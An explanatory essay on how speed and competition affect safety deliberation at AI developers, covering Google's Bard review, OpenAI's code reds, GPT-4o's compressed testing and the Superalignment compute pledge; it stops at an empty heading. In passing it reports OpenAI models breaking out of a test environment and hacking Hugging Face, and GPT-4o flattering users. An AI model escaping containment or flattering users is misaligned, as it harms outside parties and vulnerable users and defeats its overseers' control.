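# Workplace culture and safety deliberation at fast-moving AI developers

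## How speed can affect safety decisions, and what the evidence is

Frontier developers, such as Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, train AI models that are among the most capable in existence. They work fast. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* counts more than 20 model updates from OpenAI and five major model releases from Anthropic in the year to February 2026. Some of these companies' staff work on what could go wrong, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. In safety deliberation, these people and others raise risks, discuss them and weigh them against the reasons to go ahead before the company trains, tests or releases a model.

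A decision made quickly is not necessarily a bad one. OpenAI has suggested that broad release is one of the better ways to make AI safe, according to the L.A. Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Under this approach, usually called iterative deployment, the company releases systems in steps and strengthens safeguards as problems appear. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have compared it with the history of the car, which society made safer with better roads and seat belt laws while people kept driving. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed an internal culture that he said puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. To judge between these opposing views, one has to know how such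 a company makes its decisions and who takes part.

### From training to release

The developer first trains a model on very large amounts of text and other data. It then usually applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities along the way. Employees begin using it for their own work before the developer releases it to customers, normally with a system card, a report on the model's tests and risks.

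OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's path to release into three stages: research, in which models run inside closed-off computing environments; internal deployment; and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The company therefore makes safety decisions when it starts or continues a training run, when it lets employees use the model, and when it releases the model to the public.

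Safety requirements used to apply mostly at release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" dangerous capabilities needed sufficient safeguards before deployment, and only a model at the top level, "Critical", also needed them during development. The Hugging Face attack came from models that the company had not released. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and put its largest planned run on hold. By late September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it held that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of this kind. This shift makes what happens inside a company more important to outsiders, because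 a decision about training has no launch date or customers, and outsiders often learn of it only if the company or someone who works there chooses to tell them.

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's safety teams produce one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both, assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The group cannot block a launch itself, because executives can approve or reject its recommendation. A committee of the board oversees their decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also lists employee escalation among the ways the company may learn of a safety incident, along with automated monitoring, user feedback and the press.

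Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving relevant training and deployment decisions. Companies describe these arrangements in their safety frameworks, the published rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For risk governance, Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35%, xAI 16% and Google DeepMind 12%. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for having a written procedure for go/no-go decisions, but scores were low for checks on executives. Seven scored 10% or less for functions that challenge management, and seven scored zero for internal audit. Even for Anthropic, Stelling and colleagues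 could not tell whether the officer makes the decisions or advises on them.

The raters scored documents and caution that practice may differ. This caution matters for xAI, whose framework earned 50% for risk culture, the same as Anthropic's, but 5% for risk treatment, which covers the actual safeguards.

### Concepts from older industries

The vocabulary for judging how an organisation handles danger comes largely from industries that have had disasters. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 summary of the international meeting that reviewed the Chernobyl accident. The term spread without an agreed meaning, so in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that make nuclear safety an overriding priority and give safety issues "the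 attention warranted by their significance". The group wanted safety to come before production and project schedules where they conflict, and it wanted enough experienced staff that nobody had to rush safety work. It also expected every operator to say it already did all this, so it looked for visible signs that could be checked. At an AI developer, safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how the company treats a risk when no rule settles the matter.

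Production pressure is pressure to deliver on time that competes with safety work for time and resources. For example, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recount in *Unsafe at any AUC* that the Chernobyl plant delayed a planned safety test for many hours, into the night, to keep supplying power to factories with end-of-quarter quotas. The late shift that ran the test did not recognise how hazardous the conditions had become.

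Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can ask questions, object or admit mistakes without being punished. Aviation has a related idea, "just culture", which *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) describes as a culture without retaliation against people who report problems. In a cockpit, this culture can determine whether a junior pilot overrides a senior one who is making a mistake.

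The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the phrase "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. It means gradually accepting warning signs as normal because earlier ones did no visible harm. Rubber seals in the booster rockets had been damaged on earlier flights, but the shuttles had returned safely, and over time the damage came to seem like an ordinary part of flying.

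Escalation, which means passing a warning to someone with the authority to act on it, can fail to change a decision. Before Challenger's last launch, a few engineers warned repeatedly that the weather was too cold for the rockets' design. The warnings reached managers, but the launch went ahead, under pressures that Kroll and colleagues found at both NASA and its contractor.

### How urgency could cost a company its warnings

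Together, these ideas suggest that competition between companies and signals from leaders create urgency, which changes what staff do and are willing to say. Those changes would then affect which warnings reach decision-makers and how much weight those warnings get.

There is some direct evidence on competition. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's revised rules allowed it to consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Previously the company had ruled out releasing anything above "medium". Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and they note that this could lower standards across the industry if each company takes the last one's release as its baseline. Campos and colleagues trace all aspects of risk culture to the "tone at the top", meaning what senior people communicate about risk. Leaders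 can also communicate this informally. Kroll and colleagues report that Facebook's chief operating officer named a personal conference room "Only Good News".

The evidence on how speed affects work and speech comes mostly from other fields. When a project runs late, organisations often make up the time by cutting their safety margins. The US Navy lost the submarine *Scorpion* after cutting safety-critical work from an overhaul to return the vessel to service sooner. Boeing, under business pressure, argued to regulators that a flight system's good record in a military tanker was evidence enough for the 737 MAX. The airliner's version differed in ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department ran a stress test that exposed the bank's vulnerability to rising interest rates, then changed the model's assumptions, which removed the warning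 without anyone having to silence an employee. About two and a half years later, losses from rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank.

These cases all come from Kroll and colleagues, and analysts studied them because they were failures. Rushed projects that end well don't lead to inquiries, so the cases show that haste can do this kind of damage but not how often it does. Researchers have also tested some of the links one at a time, in ordinary teams and companies.

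Safety researchers disagree about whether accidents should be described as a chain of causes. Kroll and colleagues argue that accidents arise from several interacting factors, and that an orderly sequence of causes oversimplifies them. Other researchers find sequences useful. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how aviation investigators sort causes into four levels: organisational influences, supervision, working conditions and the unsafe act. An investigator using this method can find that a punishing schedule and an individual error both contributed to the same accident. The chain from competition to lost warnings is best read in the same way, as one set of contributing causes that may or may not be present in a given case.

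The chain explains a decision only if somebody saw a problem and haste or fear either kept the warning from the people deciding or made them take it less seriously. It is easy to mistake other cases for this one. Sometimes nobody noticed the danger. Sometimes the executives heard the full warning, understood it and accepted the risk. They may have judged wrongly, but the deliberation worked.

The weight an organisation gives to objections is the hardest part of safety deliberation to observe from outside. Some organisations appoint an official critic, but experiments with devil's advocates have found limited effects when colleagues see the dissent as a formality. Kroll and colleagues think permission to object is of little use unless the organisation has agreed in advance which objections will stop the work. Otherwise, staff must persuade others each time that an objection justifies stopping,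 usually with a deadline approaching.

### What insiders can and cannot show

Most of what outsiders know about these companies comes from people with some stake in the story. Resignation statements are the most visible evidence. In one week of February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, published a two-page resignation letter in which he described constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI with a *New York Times* essay against advertising in ChatGPT, and two co-founders of xAI left with friendly farewells. Tech Brew interpreted the departures as a sign that the people charged with safety were leaving over ethical concerns. That explanation fits Sharma, but it fits Hitzig less well, since her objection was to advertising, and it hardly fits the two founders. A letter like Sharma's is evidence about a company's atmosphere, but it does not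 establish that anyone skipped a particular test.

Unhappy former employees also speak publicly more often than contented staff, who have little reason to publish anything. That would make the companies look worse than they are. But many people with complaints keep quiet because they have signed confidentiality agreements, hold shares whose value depends on the company's success, or have seen what happened to colleagues who spoke. Their silence would make the companies look better. Nobody has measured either bias, so the number of public critics is a poor guide to the number of private ones.

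Friendly memoirs by former staff tend to be better on details of daily life, such as how long people worked, who could approve what, and how a project started. But the writers may still own shares in the company and have friends there, and they usually saw only one team up close. It is also easy to remember a successful project fondly, including its dangerous parts.

Anonymous interviews let reporters hear from current employees, and a good reporter can check several accounts against one another. Readers cannot, and they do not know whether a source attended a meeting or heard about it secondhand. If the company denies the story, outsiders may have no way to settle the dispute. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026; OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness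 team*). Dismissals raise the same difficulty. Tech Brew relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI fired a safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, over alleged sexual discrimination, which she denies. She had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT. The timing is suggestive, but it does not establish that her opposition led to the firing.

A company's own account of an incident, often called a post-mortem, draws on logs and records that no outsider has. The most credible parts are those that embarrass the company, because it gains little by inventing them. In its August 2026 post, for example, OpenAI conceded that its monitoring had not covered all the training and test runs in which models used tools. But the post is almost entirely about technical controls. OpenAI did not identify who made the earlier decisions or say whether any employee had objected to them. Public databases of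 AI incidents do not provide this information either, because reporting is voluntary and, as Ezell and colleagues note, companies usually leave out the sensitive material that would help explain a failure.

Courts can force such material into the open, but filings and testimony differ greatly as evidence. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, the state dismisses OpenAI's statements about the Hugging Face attack as self-serving and blames the company's culture. It makes its own factual allegations "based on information and belief", which means it believes them to be true but doesn't claim to know them first-hand. Testimony under oath is stronger because a witness who lies risks prosecution and the other side can ask questions, but it covers only what the lawyers chose to ask, often years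 later. The messages, minutes and test results that a lawsuit brings out are usually stronger evidence than either, because people wrote them before they knew how things would end. They are also the most likely to show whether a warning reached the person making the decision.

Outside evaluators who work within the company are a newer source of evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four such organisations, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose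 the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

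## Google's "code red" and the release of Bard, 2022 to 2023

Google released its chatbot Bard in March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Outsiders can follow the internal review of Bard more closely than most such decisions because reporters obtained screenshots of staff discussions and a recording of a manager. The fullest account is Bloomberg's April 2023 investigation, available in Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). It draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers.

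Since releasing Bard in 2023, Google has dropped the name, merged its AI divisions and twice changed who runs them. What happened that year is therefore weak evidence of how it reviews models in 2026, though it is better evidence of how quickly competition can change a large company's habits.

### How a cautious company changed pace

Before ChatGPT, Google had already built a chatbot called Meena, which it announced in 2020 but considered too risky to release to the public, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 New York Times report reprinted by Communications Today. The Times spoke to 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft. Even Google's engineers could find it hard to get access to the most advanced models.

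Google was cautious about products, but it still came into conflict with internal critics. In 2020 it stopped Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team, from publishing a paper on the dangers of large language models. It had pushed both of them out by February 2021. The reasons are contested. Gebru had also criticised the company's diversity efforts, and Google accused Mitchell of breaking its code of conduct by saving work emails to a personal account. More than a dozen of Bloomberg's sources called the departures a turning point. Such events can have a chilling effect, in which staff keep quiet after seeing what happened to others who spoke. After the departures, Google promised to double the size of its AI ethics team.

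Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Google was treating it as a "code red" threat to its search business, according to a Times report relayed in SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022). The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had spent little time at the company since giving up their daily roles in 2019. In December 2022 they met several times with executives, reviewed the AI product strategy, approved plans and pitched ideas for chatbot features, according to the Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin*.

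Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, met the research and safety executives on its Advanced Technology Review Council. He told them that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was pushing hard for a release and that they should fast-track AI projects. Some of the executives answered that they would maintain safety standards. Jen Gennai, who directed the Responsible Innovation group, attended the meeting and later told her staff that Walker's message was "What are your concerns? Let's get in line," according to a recording the Times reviewed.

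A Google presentation described a "Green Lane" that would speed up approval by the employees who check products for fairness and ethics. The company also planned to let development teams do some reviews of their own work, and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept.

In a December meeting, Gennai told her group more concretely what this meant. Google scores its products in several categories before release. She said child safety still required 100%, but for "fairness", the company's term for reducing bias, 80 or 85% might be enough for a launch, rather than 99%. Google lowered the standard because a competitor had launched a product, not because it had learned that bias mattered less than it had thought. There is still a reasonable case for the change, since a company that demands perfection in every category will never release anything, and Gennai did not relax the requirement for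 child safety.

### The review of Bard

Pichai announced Bard in February 2023 as an "experimental conversational A.I. service" (Fortune, 2023). Bard gave a wrong answer at its public unveiling. An employee working on AI told Fortune that month that Google was "trying to respond super quickly".

Shortly before the March release, Google asked employees to test Bard. One called it "a pathological liar" and another "cringe-worthy". A third wrote that when asked how to land a plane, Bard regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash. A fourth had received answers about scuba diving that would probably cause serious injury or death. In February, an employee had posted in an internal message group: "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the post, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong on simple questions.

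Staff objected in front of thousands of colleagues, and the formal reviewers objected too, so fear of speaking doesn't explain the launch, whatever effect the departures of Gebru and Mitchell had. What the reviewers' manager did with their warning is still disputed.

In March two members of Gennai's group submitted a risk evaluation. They believed Bard was not ready despite its safeguards and recommended blocking the release, two people familiar with the process told the Times. These people said Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled the evaluation.

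Gennai disputes this. She told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, it was not the reviewers' place to say whether Google should proceed. She also said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks to the document. She told Bloomberg in a statement that the decision had not been hers alone, and that she had passed the expanded analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

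The two sides contradict each other on whether Gennai softened the risks. They are closer on the recommendation, because her explanation gives a reason for removing it rather than denying that she did. If she removed it, the senior leaders may have read a long list of risks without learning that the people who compiled it thought the product wasn't ready. They would then have missed the most important part of the warning, even if every item on the list was accurate. The leaders may also have known about the recommendation from elsewhere and gone ahead anyway, in which case the reviewers were heard and overruled. Neither version of the document is public, so outsiders cannot tell.

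Google called Bard an experiment on the grounds that a limited release, with disclaimers and continued training, would be safer. It told the Times that it chose this form because of the internal debates; if so, the objections had some effect. Employees told Bloomberg that leaders used the label because they thought the public would forgive the shortcomings of anything called an experiment. Both motives could have been present. Google did open Bard only to some users at first, which limited how many people were exposed to bad advice. By Gennai's own account, though, the label was also why her reviewers could not recommend against the launch.

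### How the ethics staff saw their position

The current and former workers who spoke to Bloomberg described the ethics group as disempowered and demoralised. They said staff responsible for the safety and ethics of new products had been told not to get in the way of the generative AI tools or try to kill them, and that ethics employees had come to see speaking up as futile. Two employees said ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary. The exceptions included research papers, some cloud products and customer deals, and sensitive areas such as biometrics and children. One former employee had asked to work on fairness in machine learning. Managers objected that it interfered with the employee's "real work", and it affected the employee's performance review.

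Google also introduced guidelines for the internal mailing lists and channels where employees had once raised their doubts. Google said the guidelines were meant to reduce toxicity, but several employees thought the company was policing speech. When Google laid off about 12,000 people in January 2023, the responsible AI team lost at least three members, including its head of governance and programs.

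Nyalleng Moorosi, a former researcher at the company, explained why the job was uncomfortable even without hostility from management. She said Google hires such people to say when a product isn't ready for the public, "and so you are slowing down the process." Doing the job well means delaying colleagues whose success depends on launching, and the code red made the delay a bigger problem for everyone else.

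Some employees disagreed that Google was being careless, telling Bloomberg that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Others thought the public should get new technology as soon as possible because feedback would improve it faster, which is close to OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams working on it. The investigation does not show how common each view was, since its eighteen sources were a tiny part of Google's workforce. Two of the critics it names, Mitchell and the research scientist El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, had also left after their own disputes with the company over research.

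Google has also denied that it acted in haste. Elizabeth Reid, a vice president of search, testified in the company's defence at the US government's antitrust trial in November 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Google VP Says Bard Chatbot Wasn’t Rushed Out to Beat Microsoft* (2023) reports that she acknowledged the wrong answer at the unveiling but rejected a government lawyer's suggestion that Google had "rushed" Bard out after Microsoft announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine. Her denial may be accurate about Microsoft, since Google had begun to hurry two months before that announcement. It is harder to reconcile with Walker's instruction to fast-track AI projects, which Gennai described to her own staff, not to a reporter or a court.

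### Which of the predicted harms occurred

The testers had complained most often that Bard got things wrong, and an Associated Press reporter found the same within days of its release. *Google's AI-powered Bard is put to the test* (Liedtke, 2023) recounts that, over several hours, Bard did well on some questions, made errors on others, and generated a statement that it was not perfect.

The most frightening prediction, that following Bard's advice would harm a pilot or diver, is not known to have come true. This doesn't show that the testers were mistaken, because they were describing answers they had received, and an answer can injure someone only if a person acts on it. Injuries were unlikely because few people learn to land a plane from a chatbot. The limited release and the disclaimers probably lowered the chance further, which counts in favour of the executives' decision.

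Gennai's group had documented wider concerns about chatbots before it reviewed Bard. Besides false information, it expected harm to users who became emotionally attached, and "tech-facilitated violence" through mass harassment online. No prominent harassment campaign has been traced to Bard. Emotional attachment did become a serious problem, but Bard did not make it visible in 2023, and the best-known cases involve ChatGPT. By December 2025, more than two years after the group identified the danger, OpenAI faced several lawsuits alleging that it had contributed to users' suicides (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*).

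Google's most embarrassing failures came in 2024, under the new name Gemini. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*, recall that its image generator depicted Vikings and Nazis as black, and that Gemini later recommended glue as a pizza topping. Bard's testers had complained about errors like the glue advice, but the images resulted from an attempt to make the model less likely to produce toxic pictures. The lowered fairness threshold alone would have suggested the opposite mistake.

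The reviewers were right that Bard was unreliable, but Google released it without any known catastrophe. A good outcome like this can lead managers to conclude that they can safely set aside the next negative review too, a risk known as the normalisation of deviance. Nobody has shown that Google's managers drew this conclusion.

### Google's later releases

In 2025 critics turned their attention to Google's reports on its models. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March but published its model card, the company's equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. Google again explained that the release was experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind, its AI division, of breaking safety commitments it had made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Google said it was keeping them. A company can finish its tests before a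 release and be slow to write them up, but until it publishes the report, outsiders cannot check what it tested, even though users already have the model. Google also delayed Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode for harder problems, for safety evaluations before releasing it in December 2025.

The pressure for speed returned in 2026. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) reports, citing anonymous sources, that Brin told hundreds of employees at an April town hall that Google DeepMind needed to move faster. He had already recommended a 60-hour working week in a 2025 memo. By August, Google had nevertheless delayed its flagship Gemini model by two months. The sources attributed the delay to internal tests in which the model lagged behind rivals in areas such as coding. Four of them also blamed Google's bureaucracy for its slower releases. That month, Koray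 Kavukcuoglu replaced Demis Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind and took over the final say on its major decisions.

### OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025

Google's release of Gemini 3 alarmed OpenAI three years after ChatGPT had alarmed Google. About two weeks after the release, on 1 December 2025, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. OpenAI had declared code reds before. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that leaders do so when they want staff to drop lower-priority tasks and concentrate on a single goal. The company ranks urgency from yellow through orange to red, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. In October, when the level was orange, the head of ChatGPT had told employees that OpenAI aimed to increase daily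 users by 5% before the end of the year.

OpenAI planned to spend eight weeks on ChatGPT and the models behind it. Altman postponed work on advertising, on AI agents for shopping and health, and on a personal assistant called Pulse. He also wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora. To speed up ChatGPT, OpenAI held daily calls and temporarily moved people between teams. It released the model GPT-5.2 on 11 December and an image generator five days later.

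Google's code red changed how reviewers approved products. Published accounts of OpenAI's code red describe a change in what people worked on, which threatens safety deliberation less directly. The projects listed as postponed were all commercial, and delaying a product such as a shopping agent also delays any risks it carries.

The timing of GPT-5.2 is weak evidence of haste. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red helped with the release but did not determine its date, and that the company releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed the safety protocols. Outside customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI had a working version before Altman's memo. According to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, some employees reportedly asked for a delay, but they wanted more time to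 improve the model, which need not mean making it safer. None of the staff quoted in this coverage said the code red had shortened a safety test, though employees had said safety tests were shortened for earlier OpenAI launches.

Staff comments about safety were more general. An employee who worked on ChatGPT told Kahn and colleagues that the company had been getting distracted and would now focus: "For us working on ChatGPT, it's good." People elsewhere in the company were less happy. Ten current and former employees described a shift of resources from experimental research to the language models behind ChatGPT in a Financial Times article, which also appeared in The Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Researchers in other areas were often refused computing power or given too little to test their ideas. One former employee said that OpenAI had "less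 of a luxury to slow down" because competitors could pull ahead.

The part of the article most clearly linked to safety concerns Andrea Vallone, who led research on how OpenAI's models should behave and left for Anthropic in January 2026. Two people familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission, to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. She did not comment. The mission may have been difficult as much because of the problem itself as because of any lack of support. Chen rejected the article's wider account and said long-term research still received most of OpenAI's computing power and investment.

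One instruction in Altman's memo bore on safety more directly than the schedule did. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that he told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". These signals include users' one-click ratings of answers, which OpenAI can use in training alongside professional evaluators' judgements. They raise engagement, but earlier in 2025 a heavier reliance on them had helped make GPT-4o so flattering that critics accused it of worsening some users' severe mental health problems. Altman believed that the company had dealt with the worst of this. Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025), a column whose author discloses having a partner who works at Anthropic, expressed less confidence and argued that arguments for growth and engagement were increasingly prevailing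 inside OpenAI. It also noted that OpenAI reported better responses from GPT-5.2 to prompts about suicide, self-harm and mental health.

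## Two GPT-4o launch decisions at OpenAI, May 2024 and April 2025

GPT-4o, which became overly flattering in 2025, was the default model in ChatGPT for more than a year. OpenAI launched it on 13 May 2024 and replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. Insiders have described two decisions about it in some detail. Before the launch, OpenAI set a date and then fitted its safety tests into about a week. Eleven months later it released an update, withdrew it within days and explained publicly what had gone wrong. Both decisions look hasty, but OpenAI made the second after some of its expert testers had doubts about the update.

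### A week of tests before a fixed date

The main account of the 2024 launch is a *Washington Post* report from that July, reprinted in the Sun Journal. In 2023, OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models for dangers such as helping users build biological weapons. That December it published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, and GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply the new rules.

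OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o and invited staff to a launch party before safety testing began. Three people familiar with the matter told the *Post* that members of the safety team felt pressured to speed through the tests to meet the date. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. The testers compressed the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees.

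OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, and had held back some multimedia features to continue safety work on them. A representative of the preparedness team, who spoke anonymously, agreed that the evaluations took one week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but he considered a week sufficient. He had seen in April that time would be tight. He and the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed for a few weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that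 testing could start as soon as the model was ready.

The fallback plan is a good answer to much of the criticism about the party, because with a tested version in reserve, OpenAI could plan a celebration without assuming the newest version would pass. The plan also shows that leaders took a warning about the schedule seriously a month ahead.

But the plan depended on somebody recognising a bad result in time, and the representative had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. Reviewers need more time to debate a borderline score than to recognise a terrible one, and when a public launch is a few days away, they have a reason to interpret a borderline score generously. Nobody has reported that GPT-4o produced such a score. The employees who complained had expected the model to pass, but were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new procedure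 as an afterthought.

The 2024 launch is therefore a clear case of production pressure. It is a poor example of a lost warning, because managers knew that staff were worried about the process. The longer-term risk was that rushed testing would become normal because it had led to no visible bad result. OpenAI seemed to recognize this. The representative recalled that the team had concluded, "Let's not do it again," and Held said the company would allow more time in future.

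In complaints from November 2025, plaintiffs allege that Sam Altman learned Google would unveil its Gemini model on 14 May 2024 and ordered OpenAI to launch GPT-4o a day earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. Florida's attorney general, who sued in June 2026, alleges that safety staff demanded more time and that Altman personally overruled them, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*.

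No court has established either claim. The complaints repeat remarks that the preparedness representative made to the *Post*, so they do not independently confirm the one-week test. The allegation about Altman would be important new information if messages or testimony supported it, because the *Post*'s sources did not identify anyone who had refused a request for more time.

The preparedness team also tested for a different kind of harm from the one at issue in many of these lawsuits. It was looking for catastrophic abilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, while the families suing OpenAI mostly describe a chatbot that befriended vulnerable people and encouraged their suicidal thoughts. Another month of the team's tests might have revealed nothing about this behavior.

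### Leike's resignation and the 20% pledge

Both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which researched how to control future AI systems much smarter than people, left within days of the launch. One, the co-founder Ilya Sutskever, had been absent from the company since November 2023, when he voted with the board to fire Altman and then changed his mind. The other, Jan Leike, publicly criticized the company as he left, writing on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He added that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time.

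Despite its timing, Leike's statement is weak evidence about the GPT-4o tests. His team worked on a longer-term problem, and his most specific complaint was that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned in February, spoke more directly about launches in a podcast interview, describing a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. He left before the GPT-4o tests, so he must have been describing earlier work, which suggests that OpenAI had also rushed safety work before the May launch.

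Leike's complaint about computing power concerned a public promise. OpenAI announced the team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) and said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of controlling superintelligent AI. Compute means the processing power of specialised chips, which AI researchers need for almost any large experiment. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received close to that amount, according to six people familiar with its work.

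OpenAI allocated computing power every quarter, and researchers could request more between budgets. Kahn's sources said the Superalignment team got far less than it had been promised in the quarterly budget and that executives routinely rejected its requests for more. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, while Murati and others took part in the decisions. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

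Five sources said the team's shortage of computing power worsened after the failed attempt to remove Altman. The team had lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. A sixth source said the shortage had existed from the start. Office politics hurt the team badly if the five are right, but if the sixth is, the company never gave the promise much weight, even when a co-founder was there to defend it.

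Whether OpenAI broke the pledge depends partly on what the pledge meant. One source said the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it in the last year. The pledge also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. That computing power was for the problem as a whole, and the company expected many teams to contribute to solving it.

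In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* that the team had between 1 and 2% of the company's computing power, according to four people who worked on or closely with the team. Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*. This percentage and the promised one may not measure the same thing, so the team didn't necessarily get a tenth or less of what was promised. If, hypothetically, OpenAI had tripled its computing power since the announcement and had chosen to deliver 5% of the 2023 amount each year, the team's share of the new total would be about 1.7%, and the company would be on schedule.

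Other evidence makes this generous interpretation hard to believe. A researcher told *The New Yorker* that most of the team's computing power came from the oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. Leike complained to Murati, who reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she had thought the company was on schedule, she could have told him so. OpenAI then disbanded the team less than a year into the four-year period. The company disputes the researchers' belief that it reserved better hardware for work that made money, and it did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

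Leike later called the 20% commitment "a pretty effective retention tool". Some researchers may have passed up other jobs because they expected resources that did not arrive.

Besides complaining to Murati, Leike emailed the board before the team was dissolved. In the email, which Florida quotes in its complaint, he wrote that OpenAI was putting product and revenue first, then AI capabilities, "with alignment and safety coming third". He resigned after failing to persuade Murati and the board.

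Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him publicly and agreed that the company had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They also described a different approach, with more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theoretical methods for controlling future ones. A reasonable argument for this approach is that researchers can learn things from a real model that they can't learn from a hypothetical one, but it also makes the tests before each launch more important.

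### From months of testing to days

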